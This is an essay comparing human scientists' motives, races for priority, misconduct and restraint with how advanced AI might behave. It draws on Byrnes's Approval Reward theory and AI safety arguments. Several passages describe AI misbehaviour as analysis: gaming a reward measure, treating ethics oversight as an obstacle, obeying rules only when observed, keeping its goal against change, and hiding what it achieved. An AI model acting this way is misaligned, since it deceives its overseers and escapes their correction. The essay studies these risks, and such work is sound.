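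The study matched each collaborator with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator had not died, and compared how the two groups' output changed. For example, if a collaborator's output fell from 10 papers a year to 9.5 while her match's rose from 10 to 10.3, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 8% (0.95 ÷ 1.03 − 1). The economists weighted each paper by how often other papers cited the journal that published it.

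After losing a star researcher, collaborators saw their output fall by 5% to 8%, and it did not recover. The fall became clear only after three or four years, and it grew with time. Across 47 collaborators, it equals the work of two to four of them, in addition to the star's own.

One explanation for collaborators' losses after a star's death is that stars help their collaborators get grants and jobs. But collaborators did not lose significantly more when the star had recently sat on grant review panels, was central to the network of elite scientists, or had trained them. Another explanation is that teams lost a member whose skills they could not replace. But most of the collaborations were already over, and the average pair had last published together more than nine years before the death. Close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more than others, and the difference could have been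 due to chance.

The losses were larger for collaborators who worked on topics closer to the star's, and when the star's work was highly cited. The economists concluded that these collaborators had lost a source of ideas. They were cautious about ruling out favours, because stars might have helped people in ways the data did not record, such as by speaking to a journal editor for them.

In a follow-up study, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at whole fields after a star's death, as Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) reports. Collaborators published much less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published 8% more. Their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many of these researchers were new to the field. So a star can help her collaborators while discouraging outsiders.

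A star may make outsiders think a field is closed to them and so disturb the division of labour that Kitcher described. The deaths of stars show that stars matter to the people around them. They don't show that a discovery would never have happened without the star, or whether stars have more drive than their colleagues.

### What eminent scientists are like

The psychologist Gregory Feist's *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (1998) combined earlier studies of creative people in science and the arts. Creative people were generally more open to new experiences, more self-confident, driven, ambitious, dominant, hostile and impulsive, and less conventional and conscientious. The largest differences were in openness, conscientiousness, self-acceptance, hostility and impulsiveness, rather than in drive or ambition.

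Matuschak's *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits* lists some of Feist's figures for how creative scientists differ in personality from a comparison group. The gap between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (d), was 0.50 for independence, 0.39 for extraversion and 0.31 for openness. Even a d of 0.50 leaves a large overlap. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen creative scientist would be more independent than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group only about 64% of the time.

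Roberts, Feist and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer*, found a similar profile in a later review: high openness, dominance, ambition and intelligence, and low agreeableness. But most of the scientists in these studies worked in the 20th century, and the review calls for new tests on people other than older white men. The profile may partly reflect the traits that mid-20th-century laboratories rewarded in men.

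Some evidence suggests that effort matters too. The psychologist Anne Roe, who interviewed 64 eminent American scientists around 1950, was struck by how absorbed they were in their work, often at night and on weekends. *The Scientist*'s "Motivation Mojo" reports that Feist's 2006 book lists "an exceptional amount of motivation" among the predictors of eminence, along with self-confidence, openness and tolerance.

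Long hours alone cannot explain a fiftyfold difference in output, because someone who works 80 hours a week has only twice as much time as someone who works 40. Drive may matter more because it keeps a person on one difficult problem for years, as Capecchi's did, which a count of hours would not measure.

The evidence for ability is also incomplete. *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) followed intellectually talented children for 35 years. Their abilities and preferences at 13 helped predict the kind of eminence they reached, such as in science or in law. Because all the children were talented, the study is better evidence about which fields talented people excel in than about why a few achieve more than the rest. Simonton (2008) wrote that after more than a century of research, psychologists had still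 not shown empirically that scientific talent exists.

### What mildness would cost

People who share Yudkowsky's view can argue that discoveries come mainly from unusually ambitious and persistent people, so it doesn't matter that the typical scientist is mild. On this argument, an AI built to be as relaxed as an average scientist would have an average scientist's output, and its developers would be under pressure to make it more driven.

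One counterargument is that drive is only one of the things that distinguish top scientists. If the others are ability, luck or position, engineers could build an AI with great ability and ordinary drive that would do science almost as well as one with exceptional drive.

Eminent scientists would be unusually driven even if drive had only a modest effect on output, so observing that they are driven doesn't show that the effect is large. Suppose that ability accounts for 40% of the variance in the logarithm of output, drive for 20% and luck for 40%, all independent. The top 1% of scientists would then be about 1.2 standard deviations above average in drive, which an interviewer would certainly notice, but they would also be about 1.7 above average in both ability and luck.

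If those scientists had only average drive, their output would fall by about 41%, but about 0.8 of a standard deviation more ability would make up for the loss. People can't choose to become that much more capable, but AI developers make their systems more capable with every generation. By these numbers, mildness would reduce output without ruling out great discoveries.

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The assumption that drive and ability are independent is also doubtful, since many people gain ability through years of stubborn practice. If an AI could only acquire exceptional research skill by pursuing difficult goals for a long time, its developers could not leave out the drive. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed on a similar question, whether training an AI on science would also teach it to seek power.

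It also matters whether a scientist is driven by a problem she cannot leave alone or by the need to beat a rival. The personality studies found both independence and dominance. Independence plausibly helps a scientist find things out, while dominance and hostility may help her more in winning grants, posts and credit. If so, an AI with no career to advance would not need dominance or hostility. Ambition of that kind also leads some scientists into misconduct. The surge of good papers by outsiders after a star's death suggests that a dominant scientist can hold back her field, in which case her own citations would overestimate what science gains from her dominance.

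## What ambitious scientists do in races for priority

Eminent scientists tend to be ambitious, and in science ambition often means wanting to be first. A scientist in a race has a clear goal, a close rival and something to gain by breaking a rule. If researchers behave well only when little is at stake, we would expect them to behave worse in races.

### Merton on the struggle for credit

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists had fought so often over who discovered something first. Newton was president of the Royal Society when it appointed a committee to judge whether he or Leibniz had invented calculus first, and he secretly wrote most of the committee's report. Merton thought vanity couldn't fully explain these fights, because shy people got into them too, as did friends and bystanders who had nothing to gain.

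He argued that credit is almost the only property a scientist has. An inventor can sell a machine, but a scientist has to publish a discovery, and then anyone may use it. She keeps only "the recognition by others" that she brought it into being.

Scientists learn to value priority but also to be humble, and Merton thought these lessons pulled them in opposite directions. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin a manuscript containing the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had worked on for some 20 years without publishing. Darwin wrote to a friend that he would rather burn his whole book than have anyone think he had behaved badly. His friends presented both men's work together, and Darwin finished *On the Origin of Species* the following year. Merton thought that outright fraud was rare in science and that practices slightly beyond what scientists accept were more common.

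James Watson's memoir describes the race to find the structure of DNA, which he and Francis Crick worked out correctly. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1968) recounted features of the memoir that had surprised the public, including a rival "who must be defeated", an open wish for a Nobel Prize, and a determination to get data out of sometimes reluctant collaborators.

### What coming second costs

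Economists can observe races closely in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Each protein has one shape to find, and journals require scientists to upload that shape to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive keeps the entry secret until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the upload.

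Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which separate teams had uploaded the same structure before either entry became public. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Because both teams had finished their work, Hill and Stein could assume the losing paper would have had priority if the other team had been slower. Winning wasn't random, but it was hard to predict, and obscure teams sometimes beat famous ones.

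The losing papers received 21% fewer citations, or 79 for every 100 the winner received, which is 44% of the total. Most of the gap arose because losing papers appeared in less prominent journals. Between papers in the same journal, it was only 4%. Losing did more damage to careers, since scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

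A laboratory's reputation also affected its share of the credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an unknown one received 65% of the pair's citations, but an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists and compared their beliefs with the archive's records.

| | What scientists expected | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
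| Chance of losing the race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

Hill told Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* that scientists think the consequences of being scooped are "catastrophic" when they probably aren't. The size of this mistake matters for deciding how long to keep checking a paper. Suppose extra checks would take as long as the wait for publication. If scientists' beliefs were right, the delay would lose a paper 0.27 × 0.59 ≈ 16% of its citations on average, so only checks that improve the paper a great deal would be worth doing. On the recorded figures, the average loss is 0.03 × 0.21 ≈ 0.6%, so almost any useful check is worth the delay.

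### How racing lowers quality

A second study by Hill and Stein, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), tested whether scientists in races do worse work. In their model, a researcher can improve a project by spending longer on it but risks losing priority to a rival. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

They estimated each protein's importance from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured quality by how well the finished model fitted the experimental data and how fine a detail the data could show, neither of which depends on anyone's opinion of the paper. Scientists finished models of proteins at the 90th percentile of expected importance more than two months faster than models of those at the 10th, and the models were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in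 quality.

Important proteins might be harder to map. Hill and Stein checked this using a group of publicly funded laboratories whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These laboratories published papers on 19% of their structures, against 83% for other researchers, so they had much less reason to race. The published estimates imply that quality in these laboratories fell by about 0.3 standard deviations from the less to the more important proteins. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 to competition and consider this a cautious estimate. On the least important proteins, the two groups did about equally good work.

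Hill and Stein found that the same senior scientist did worse work on her more important proteins, so careless people choosing the popular proteins does not fully explain the lower quality. In a separate experiment, they asked researchers in several fields to imagine a project and randomly varied how much competition it faced. Those who imagined more competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers describe imagined behaviour, but they are consistent with the pattern in the archive.

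Other scientists usually corrected poor structures by solving them again. At an estimated $120,000 per repeat, Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Until it is corrected, a poor structure can be useless for designing a drug to fit the protein, which requires a fairly detailed picture. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were not detailed enough by one common standard.

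Nobody in these races had to break a rule. They received credit mainly for being first, so they gave up some quality, as Russell's warning about AI systems would lead us to expect. A maximizer that cared only about priority would have let quality fall to the lowest level a journal would accept. Structural biologists gave up less than that, either because most of them also cared about getting the protein right or because they expected reviewers to look at the quality scores, which anyone can see once the structure is public.

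### How many scientists admit to cheating

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined surveys, most of them from the United States, that asked scientists about misconduct. In seven surveys, about 2% admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, though the true average could plausibly lie between 0.9% and 4.5%. Up to a third admitted to other questionable practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling. In surveys that asked about colleagues, 14% said they knew of someone who had fabricated, falsified or modified data.

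The figures of 2% and 14% need not conflict. If 2% of scientists cheat and each scientist knows the conduct of seven or eight colleagues well, about 14% will know a cheat (1 − 0.98^7.5 ≈ 0.14). If each knows 20 colleagues that well, the same 14% implies that fewer than 1% cheat. Several people may have reported the same case, while other cases went unnoticed.

Fanelli argues that surveys asking scientists about their own misconduct must underestimate it, because dishonest scientists have good reason to hide what they did and honest ones have no reason to confess to things they didn't do. The answers also depend on wording, and only about 1% said yes when surveys asked explicitly about "fabrication" or "falsification". Some scientists who had improved their results apparently didn't think of this as falsifying them.

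In a survey of trainees at the University of California, San Diego, around 1990, 4.9% said they had modified results, but 81% said they would be willing to select, omit or fabricate data to win a grant or publish a paper. The second question did not separate leaving out an awkward measurement from inventing a whole experiment, and only 27% of the trainees replied. Still, the gap suggests that many trainees who had not cheated could imagine circumstances in which they would manipulate data.

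Dutch researchers used a method that gives people less reason to lie. In a simple version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, then ticks "yes" if it lands heads or answers honestly if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether any single "yes" is a confession, but the total gives an estimate of how many are. If 522 of 1,000 people tick "yes", about 500 did so because of the coin, so about 22 of the other 500, or 4.4%, were confessing.

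*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) used a method of this kind to estimate that, in the previous three years, 4.3% of researchers in the Netherlands had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it. These rates are about twice Fanelli's, over a much shorter period. They are also sensitive to small mistakes. In the coin example, if five of the 500 people who should answer honestly tick "yes" by accident, the estimate rises by one percentage point. At the universities where the team could calculate a response rate, only 21% replied, and they may differ from those who did not.

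About half the respondents (51.3%) said they frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice. The most common practices included leaving negative results unpublished and keeping poor notes. A tired researcher might do both without meaning to deceive anyone, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents cheated.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues also found that researchers who more strongly endorsed the norms of science had about 21% lower odds of misconduct for each standard deviation of difference. Those who thought reviewers were likely to notice bad practice had about 38% lower odds. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first is only just distinguishable from no effect. The second association may also run the other way, since researchers who have cheated successfully may have learned that reviewers miss things.

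Companies known as paper mills produce fake papers and sell authorship of them, often to people whose employers require publications for promotion. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature was doubling about every 15 years. At those rates, the suspected articles would multiply about a hundredfold and the literature would grow by about 60% over ten years. The researchers also found that 45 editors at one large journal had handled 1.3% of its articles but about 30% of the articles it later retracted.

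Part of this growth may come from better detection. The buyers are not exceptional scientists or even unusually driven people. Many of them want only one more line on a CV, and their money funds an organized system of deception.

### Hwang Woo-suk's cloned cells

Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, wanted to be the first to make stem cells from cloned human embryos. Doctors hoped to use such cells to grow replacement tissue that matched a patient's own body. In 2004 he announced in *Science* that he had made one line of these cells. In 2005 he claimed to have made 11 more, matched to patients, from only 185 eggs. The South Korean government gave him large grants and the title of "Supreme Scientist".

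Hwang's cloning did not work, so the rule that scientists must report what happened stood in his way. To show that a cell line is a clone, a laboratory compares the line's DNA with the patient's. According to the university's investigators, Hwang's team often took cells from the patient, divided them between two tubes and reported that the DNA matched. Prosecutors later concluded that a junior colleague had secretly added ordinary embryonic cells to the dishes. They said Hwang believed he had a few real clones and ordered false data for the rest.

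Ethical rules about obtaining human eggs were another obstacle. His team used more than 2,000 eggs, some from women it had paid and some from junior members of his laboratory. For more than a year he denied that any of his staff had donated eggs.

*Science*'s reviewers did not detect Hwang's fraud. A former member of his team tipped off a television programme, which lost its sponsors when it questioned Hwang, who was a national hero. In December 2005, anonymous scientists pointed out on a Korean website that photographs of supposedly different cell lines were identical. By January 2006, the university had investigated and found that both papers were based on fabricated data. In 2009 a court gave Hwang a suspended prison sentence for embezzling research money and buying eggs illegally.

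A later analysis suggested that the 2004 cells came from an egg that had begun to develop without being fertilized, which would have been a notable first if he had recognised and reported it. Another team made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, wanted to be the first to create children with edited genes. He chose CCR5, a gene HIV uses to enter cells, and recruited couples in which the father had the virus and the mother did not. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child the following year. The children had little need of the treatment, because clinics can already wash sperm so that fathers don't pass on the virus. The edits also didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene.

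Chinese rules from 2003 banned starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo and barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. A court found that He Jiankui and his colleagues had forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of the fathers. Several American scientists knew about his plan, and some urged him to drop it, but none raised a public alarm.

Nobody stopped He Jiankui in time. In November 2018, just before he was to speak at a conference in Hong Kong, a journalist found his entry in a Chinese clinical trial register and published the story. The authorities suspended his work within days, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, saying he had broken the rules in pursuit of fame and profit.

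### How far this resembles an AI gaming its score

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for a system that scores highly on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it collects might tip over a bin and collect the contents again. Hwang's team did something very similar by dividing a sample. A DNA match was supposed to show that a cell was a clone, and the team produced the match without the clone. Paper mills likewise produce publications without the research that publications are supposed to report.

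The comparison is weaker for Hwang's motives. He used a huge number of eggs trying to make real clones, and he faked the results when he failed. As far as anyone can tell, he would have much preferred to succeed, whereas the robot has no preference between dirty floors and a tipped bin. He Jiankui edited real embryos, and children were born as a result, so he wasn't gaming a measure. Like the agent that Barnett and Gillen describe, he treated an ethics committee as another obstacle to get around.

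Most scientists neither fabricate nor falsify data. Even if no one in the Dutch survey did both, more than 91% reported doing neither over three years. This is evidence of restraint in competitive careers, even allowing for some who lied. Project leaders still can't assume that everyone is honest. If 2% of scientists will fabricate something during their careers, a project with 100 independently chosen scientists has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

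The temptations were also small. A scientist who makes up a protein structure might gain a good paper and perhaps a promotion, but she risks her career. On Carlsmith's account, even weak scruples would keep her honest, so the surveys can't show how many scientists would resist an enormous and nearly certain prize. An AI facing such a choice could also do much more harm than a scientist who wastes a grant, or even than He Jiankui, who put three children at risk.

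Competing for credit also exposes people who cheat, because they gain no fame from a discovery until they announce it. Hwang had to publish his photographs, and He Jiankui had to tell the world about the twins. An AI that wanted a result for its own sake, rather than the credit, would have no reason to announce what it had done.

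## Whether researchers hold back because of their values or their limits

Hwang Woo-suk and He Jiankui broke rules to be first, but most scientists in races do not. Possible explanations are that they lack the power to do much harm, fear punishment, don't reflect enough to see what ruthless methods could achieve, or care about other people and want their approval. All of these fit an ordinary laboratory career, but they lead to different predictions about how a scientist would behave after gaining power or escaping supervision.

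| Why scientists hold back | What should happen when their situation changes |
|---|---|
| They lack power | Those who gain the means use them |
| They fear punishment | They break rules when nobody can punish them |
| They don't reflect enough | They become more ruthless when they have time to think |
| They care about people or approval | They stay restrained if the people who matter to them would object |

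### Approval Reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects future AI to be ruthless by default, so he thinks people who share this view have to explain why humans usually aren't ruthless. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he says the main reason is a drive he calls Approval Reward.

Byrnes thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to do whatever brings it reward. Eating when hungry brings a reward, pain brings a penalty, and there are dozens of other innate rewards. One depends on other people. If Ann is talking to Zoe and Zoe seems pleased with her, Ann's brain produces a reward, and if Zoe seems displeased, it produces a penalty. The signal is strongest when Ann sees Zoe as both a friend and an important person.

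Ann gets a weaker version of the signal when she only imagines Zoe's reaction. *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes's fuller account of the drive, suggests that some people may seek this small reward 10,000 times a day, and that we sometimes call the feeling pride. This reward lets Ann enjoy keeping a rule when she is alone.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to be seen following rules and to break them in private. Ann's reward instead depends on her own thoughts, which she can't hide from herself. Byrnes claims only that this would restrain her in the short term if she were certain that nobody would find out.

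He suspects the drive comes from a small circuit in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has yet identified the cells.

### How approval could sustain a long plan

Byrnes uses the drive to explain how an 18-year-old can work for 15 years to become a doctor. Reinforcement learning programs usually discount a delayed reward, multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 for each step of waiting. With an illustrative daily factor of 0.99, a reward 15 years away would keep about a trillionth of a trillionth of its value, too little to motivate anyone to take a chemistry class. The student has also never been a doctor, so she has no past reward from being one to learn from.

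According to Byrnes, the class is rewarding now because she is proud of taking it and imagines her friends' admiration. Suppose an evening of study brings her 3 units of boredom and 4 units of pride. She gains a net 1 unit each evening, so she keeps going even if the distant reward has no direct effect on her.

The drive would also make some useful plans unattractive. An agent that considered only the outcome would look into stealing an exam paper if that would save 100 evenings of work. The student feels ashamed as soon as she thinks of it, so she may never work out how to do it. Byrnes thinks this explains why people distrust anyone who follows an unusual plan that nobody admires. For example, many people assume that someone who takes a highly paid job to give the money to charity really wants the money for himself.

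Byrnes rejects the explanation that people are too unintelligent or unreflective to be ruthless. He says reflection usually makes people more restrained, because the desires they endorse are mostly ones their friends and idols would admire. He also points out that perhaps 1% of people are sociopaths, who feel little compassion or guilt, and that some of them accomplish difficult things. Everyone else can understand other people's minds and use that understanding against enemies, as when they lock prison doors because they know prisoners want to escape.

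He thinks institutions depend on the same drive, since most people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. This could explain why ambitious chemists follow the rules at all, which Kitcher's models left out. If 1% of people would help to hide a crime, a five-member ethics committee would have a corrupt majority about once in 100,000 cases. If half of all people would help, the committee would have a corrupt majority half the time under the same rules.

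### Why Byrnes expects AI to lack it

An AI built as a reinforcement learner would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers put it there, and nobody knows how to do that. The rewards that researchers use almost always depend on outward behaviour. Even a good copy of the human drive might work differently in an AI that did not grow up with a human body in a human society. Without Approval Reward, Byrnes expects the usual result of instrumental convergence. An AI that wants to cure cancer will also want to keep that goal until it succeeds, whereas people often accept that their goals will change.

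Language models are different because they learn largely by predicting what people write. Byrnes thinks they therefore behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is superficial and will break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side because he doubts that language models can lead to AI with fully general abilities.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two practical ways, by imitating people or by searching for actions that lead to the outcomes it wants. The second method tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". The paper accepts this method for playing chess or designing chips, but argues that a superintelligence that worked this way would be extremely dangerous. It also argues that imitation alone cannot produce a superintelligence,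 since people invented science and industry without anyone to copy. Developers would therefore have to change language models or replace them, and the paper predicts that either approach would lead to a ruthless system unless they find a new safety method.

A commenter objected that a model that imitated people well enough would also imitate how they invent things, and would keep their social instincts while inventing. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate someone who has learned a subject but not how she learned it, at least not well enough to master a completely new subject. Developers can test this as they try to build systems that learn over months. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, an interviewer returned to Byrnes, surprised that Anthropic's coding agent had become so capable while remaining friendly, but Byrnes still thought catastrophe very likely.

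Byrnes returned to the subject of approval in March 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, which discusses Paul Christiano's idea of building AI systems that do only what their human supervisors would want. Byrnes doubts the training methods Christiano proposed for this. A commenter on the post suggested that people might be subject to the same "alignment tax" as such an AI, losing some ability by being safe. If so, he argued, human beings would not prove that the problem can be solved.

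### Objections to Byrnes's account

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post reasoned that if approval explains so much of what people do, people must achieve things without much consequentialist planning, which would be good news for AI safety. Byrnes disagreed, saying that approval mostly affects what people want and that the abilities behind technology do come from consequentialist planning. He had been describing the median person rather than unusually independent people, a group he thinks includes most successful scientists and company founders.

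This makes great discoveries less reassuring, because the scientists who made them may be the people whom Approval Reward influences least. That would not make them ruthless, since independent people can still care about others or want the approval of a few people they admire. But evidence about ordinary people's decency does not necessarily apply to people like von Neumann.

Another reader thought the concept too flexible, since Byrnes applies it even to saving for a car, and asked what it predicts that other theories do not. This objection is serious because if someone defies everyone around her, Byrnes can still say that she is seeking the approval of a historical figure or an imaginary friend. A useful test would have to establish beforehand whose approval she cares about.

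A third suggestion was that seeking approval is a sensible policy in an uncertain world, so a clever AI might adopt it without being built to. Byrnes answered by comparing this policy to the rule of wearing boots in snow. Someone who understands the reason for the rule ignores it when the reason doesn't apply, and a selfish AI would similarly ignore people's approval whenever it had nothing to gain from it.

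Some readers disputed Byrnes's starting point. One said that the only known examples of general intelligence are deeply social, so it is odd to treat ruthlessness as natural and kindness as an addition. Byrnes replied that people can turn compassion off, as they often have toward slaves and enemies, which suggests it is separable from intelligence. Another reader thought that people do seek power ruthlessly and cooperate because open aggression tends to fail. Byrnes answered that if people were like that, they would not spend their evenings watching television.

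Scholars also disagree about how much of norm-following is innate. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a set of psychological mechanisms for learning norms, obeying them and punishing people who don't. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, challenges the theory that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for rules, and proposes that more of this ability comes from culture. Her criticism applies less to Byrnes's drive, which responds to people's feelings rather than to rules. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* takes a view close to Byrnes's, arguing that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history.

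### The atomic scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of spying. They let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues the real reason, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

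His values are the simplest explanation for his decision. He was free to continue, so he didn't leave for lack of power, and fear doesn't explain his choice because leaving brought him under suspicion. He also gave up any approval he might have won by explaining himself to colleagues. Byrnes could still say that he was motivated by the imagined approval of people outside the laboratory.

Rotblat's 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* describes why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to end the war with Japan first, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that much of what looked like moral restraint in his colleagues' earlier careers was a lack of opportunity to do harm.

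In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. The Franck Report argued mainly from consequences, warning that a surprise attack would cost the United States the trust of other countries and start an arms race. In July Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped to start the project, collected 70 signatures on a petition, which never reached the President, asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender.

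A poll of 150 scientists at the same laboratory that month found only 15% in favour of using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular choice, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though the question did not define "military demonstration".

The Chicago scientists had finished most of their work by then, while those at Los Alamos were hurrying toward the first test. The Chicago scientists had more time to think, and many became more cautious. This counts against the idea that people behave well because they don't reflect enough. It is weaker evidence that they would have held back if they had to make a real sacrifice, because they could not decide how the government used the bomb and their own part was nearly complete.

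### Biologists who paused

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer certain experiments of this kind. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

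As far as anyone knows, laboratories observed the pause. They had the skills to continue, and work in the field could win a Nobel Prize, as Berg's did in 1980. But the pause lasted only months for most experiments and applied to everyone equally, so nobody had to fall behind rivals by obeying it. Szilard had made a similar request in 1939, when he asked physicists not to publish measurements that might help Germany build a bomb, but a group in Paris published anyway.

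Self-interest also helped at Asilomar. An escaped microbe would have threatened laboratory workers first, and lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that people who fell ill might sue them. Many participants hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from regulating them. Some researchers broke the rules once competition returned. In 1977 journalists reported that a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the authorities had certified it.

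In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria. The scientists asked others not to create such organisms unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had stopped their own work toward mirror cells.

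Scientists lose something when they give up a research programme, so this is real restraint. However, nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and the scientists who signed the letter thought it was at least ten years away. A mirror bacterium would also endanger whoever made it, so a scientist who was indifferent to other people but wanted to survive would have signed too. Rotblat's case is more informative because his own safety didn't depend on what he did.

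### Engineers and doctors without the usual checks

The V-2, which Germany first fired at cities in 1944, was the first long-range ballistic missile. Prisoners built it in tunnels near the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp. About 60,000 people passed through the camp and its branches, and about 20,000 died. The missile killed several thousand people, mostly in London and Antwerp.

Some of the V-2's engineers sought prisoner labor themselves. According to the historian Michael Neufeld, Arthur Rudolph, who was responsible for production, visited an aircraft factory that used camp prisoners in April 1943 and recommended the same arrangement for the V-2. He saw better secrecy as one advantage. In August 1944 Wernher von Braun, the missile's chief designer, wrote that he had gone to the Buchenwald camp to look for prisoners with technical skills.

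Fear is part of the explanation, since the Gestapo held von Braun for about two weeks in 1944. But Rudolph made his recommendation because he had calculated how to get missiles built, not reluctantly in response to a threat. Barnett and Gillen would expect this behaviour from a capable planner with a missing constraint.

After the war both men worked for the United States. Von Braun directed the NASA centre that developed the Saturn V, and Rudolph managed the rocket's development. They used paid workers and answered to Congress. Their values may have changed, but a simpler explanation is that American law and custom ruled out the forced labour that Germany had offered them. In 1984 Rudolph left the country and gave up his citizenship rather than contest a case about his wartime conduct.

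Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit that developed biological weapons in occupied China. Its staff, led by the army doctor Shiro Ishii, infected prisoners with plague and other diseases, froze their limbs, and cut some of them open alive. They killed at least 3,000 people in experiments. American officials later gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for their data, and some of the unit's doctors went on to senior posts in Japanese medicine.

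Sociopaths, at Byrnes's figure of 1%, cannot easily account for this. Ishii would have had to screen about 5,000 ordinary researchers to find 50. He could choose people who seemed willing, but many of his staff had conventional careers before and after the war.

A better explanation, from Byrnes's theory, is that the drive can fail to respond to some people. *Social drives 2* lists ways this can happen, including seeing someone as an enemy or as unimportant. Staff of Unit 731 called their prisoners "logs". Some also described human subjects as monkeys in scientific papers, which suggests they knew outsiders would condemn them. They could get their colleagues' approval every day, and the prisoners' disapproval did not matter to them. On a much smaller scale, one of Byrnes's commenters reported that he began to feel proud of selfish acts after he deliberately replaced the person whose approval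 he imagined with a fictional character.

### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tried to measure what power does to people, but several famous results have not held up. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and Philip Zimbardo stopped the study after six days. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used the study's archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards to be tough. In a similar British study that Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam published in 2006, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

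Other studies asked people to remember a time when they had power. In one from 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues then asked participants to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who had recalled having power drew it facing themselves, so that it looked backward to others, almost three times as often as those who had recalled being powerless. *Many Labs 3*, a 2016 project that tried to replicate ten findings with more than 3,000 people, found no effect. Briefly remembering power is also very different from having it.

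In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power to decide how much they and their followers would earn. These leaders could take more for themselves at the group's expense, and those with more followers or more options were more likely to do so. People who had scored higher on honesty took less at first, but over time power affected them too. The stakes were small, and the result needs independent replication.

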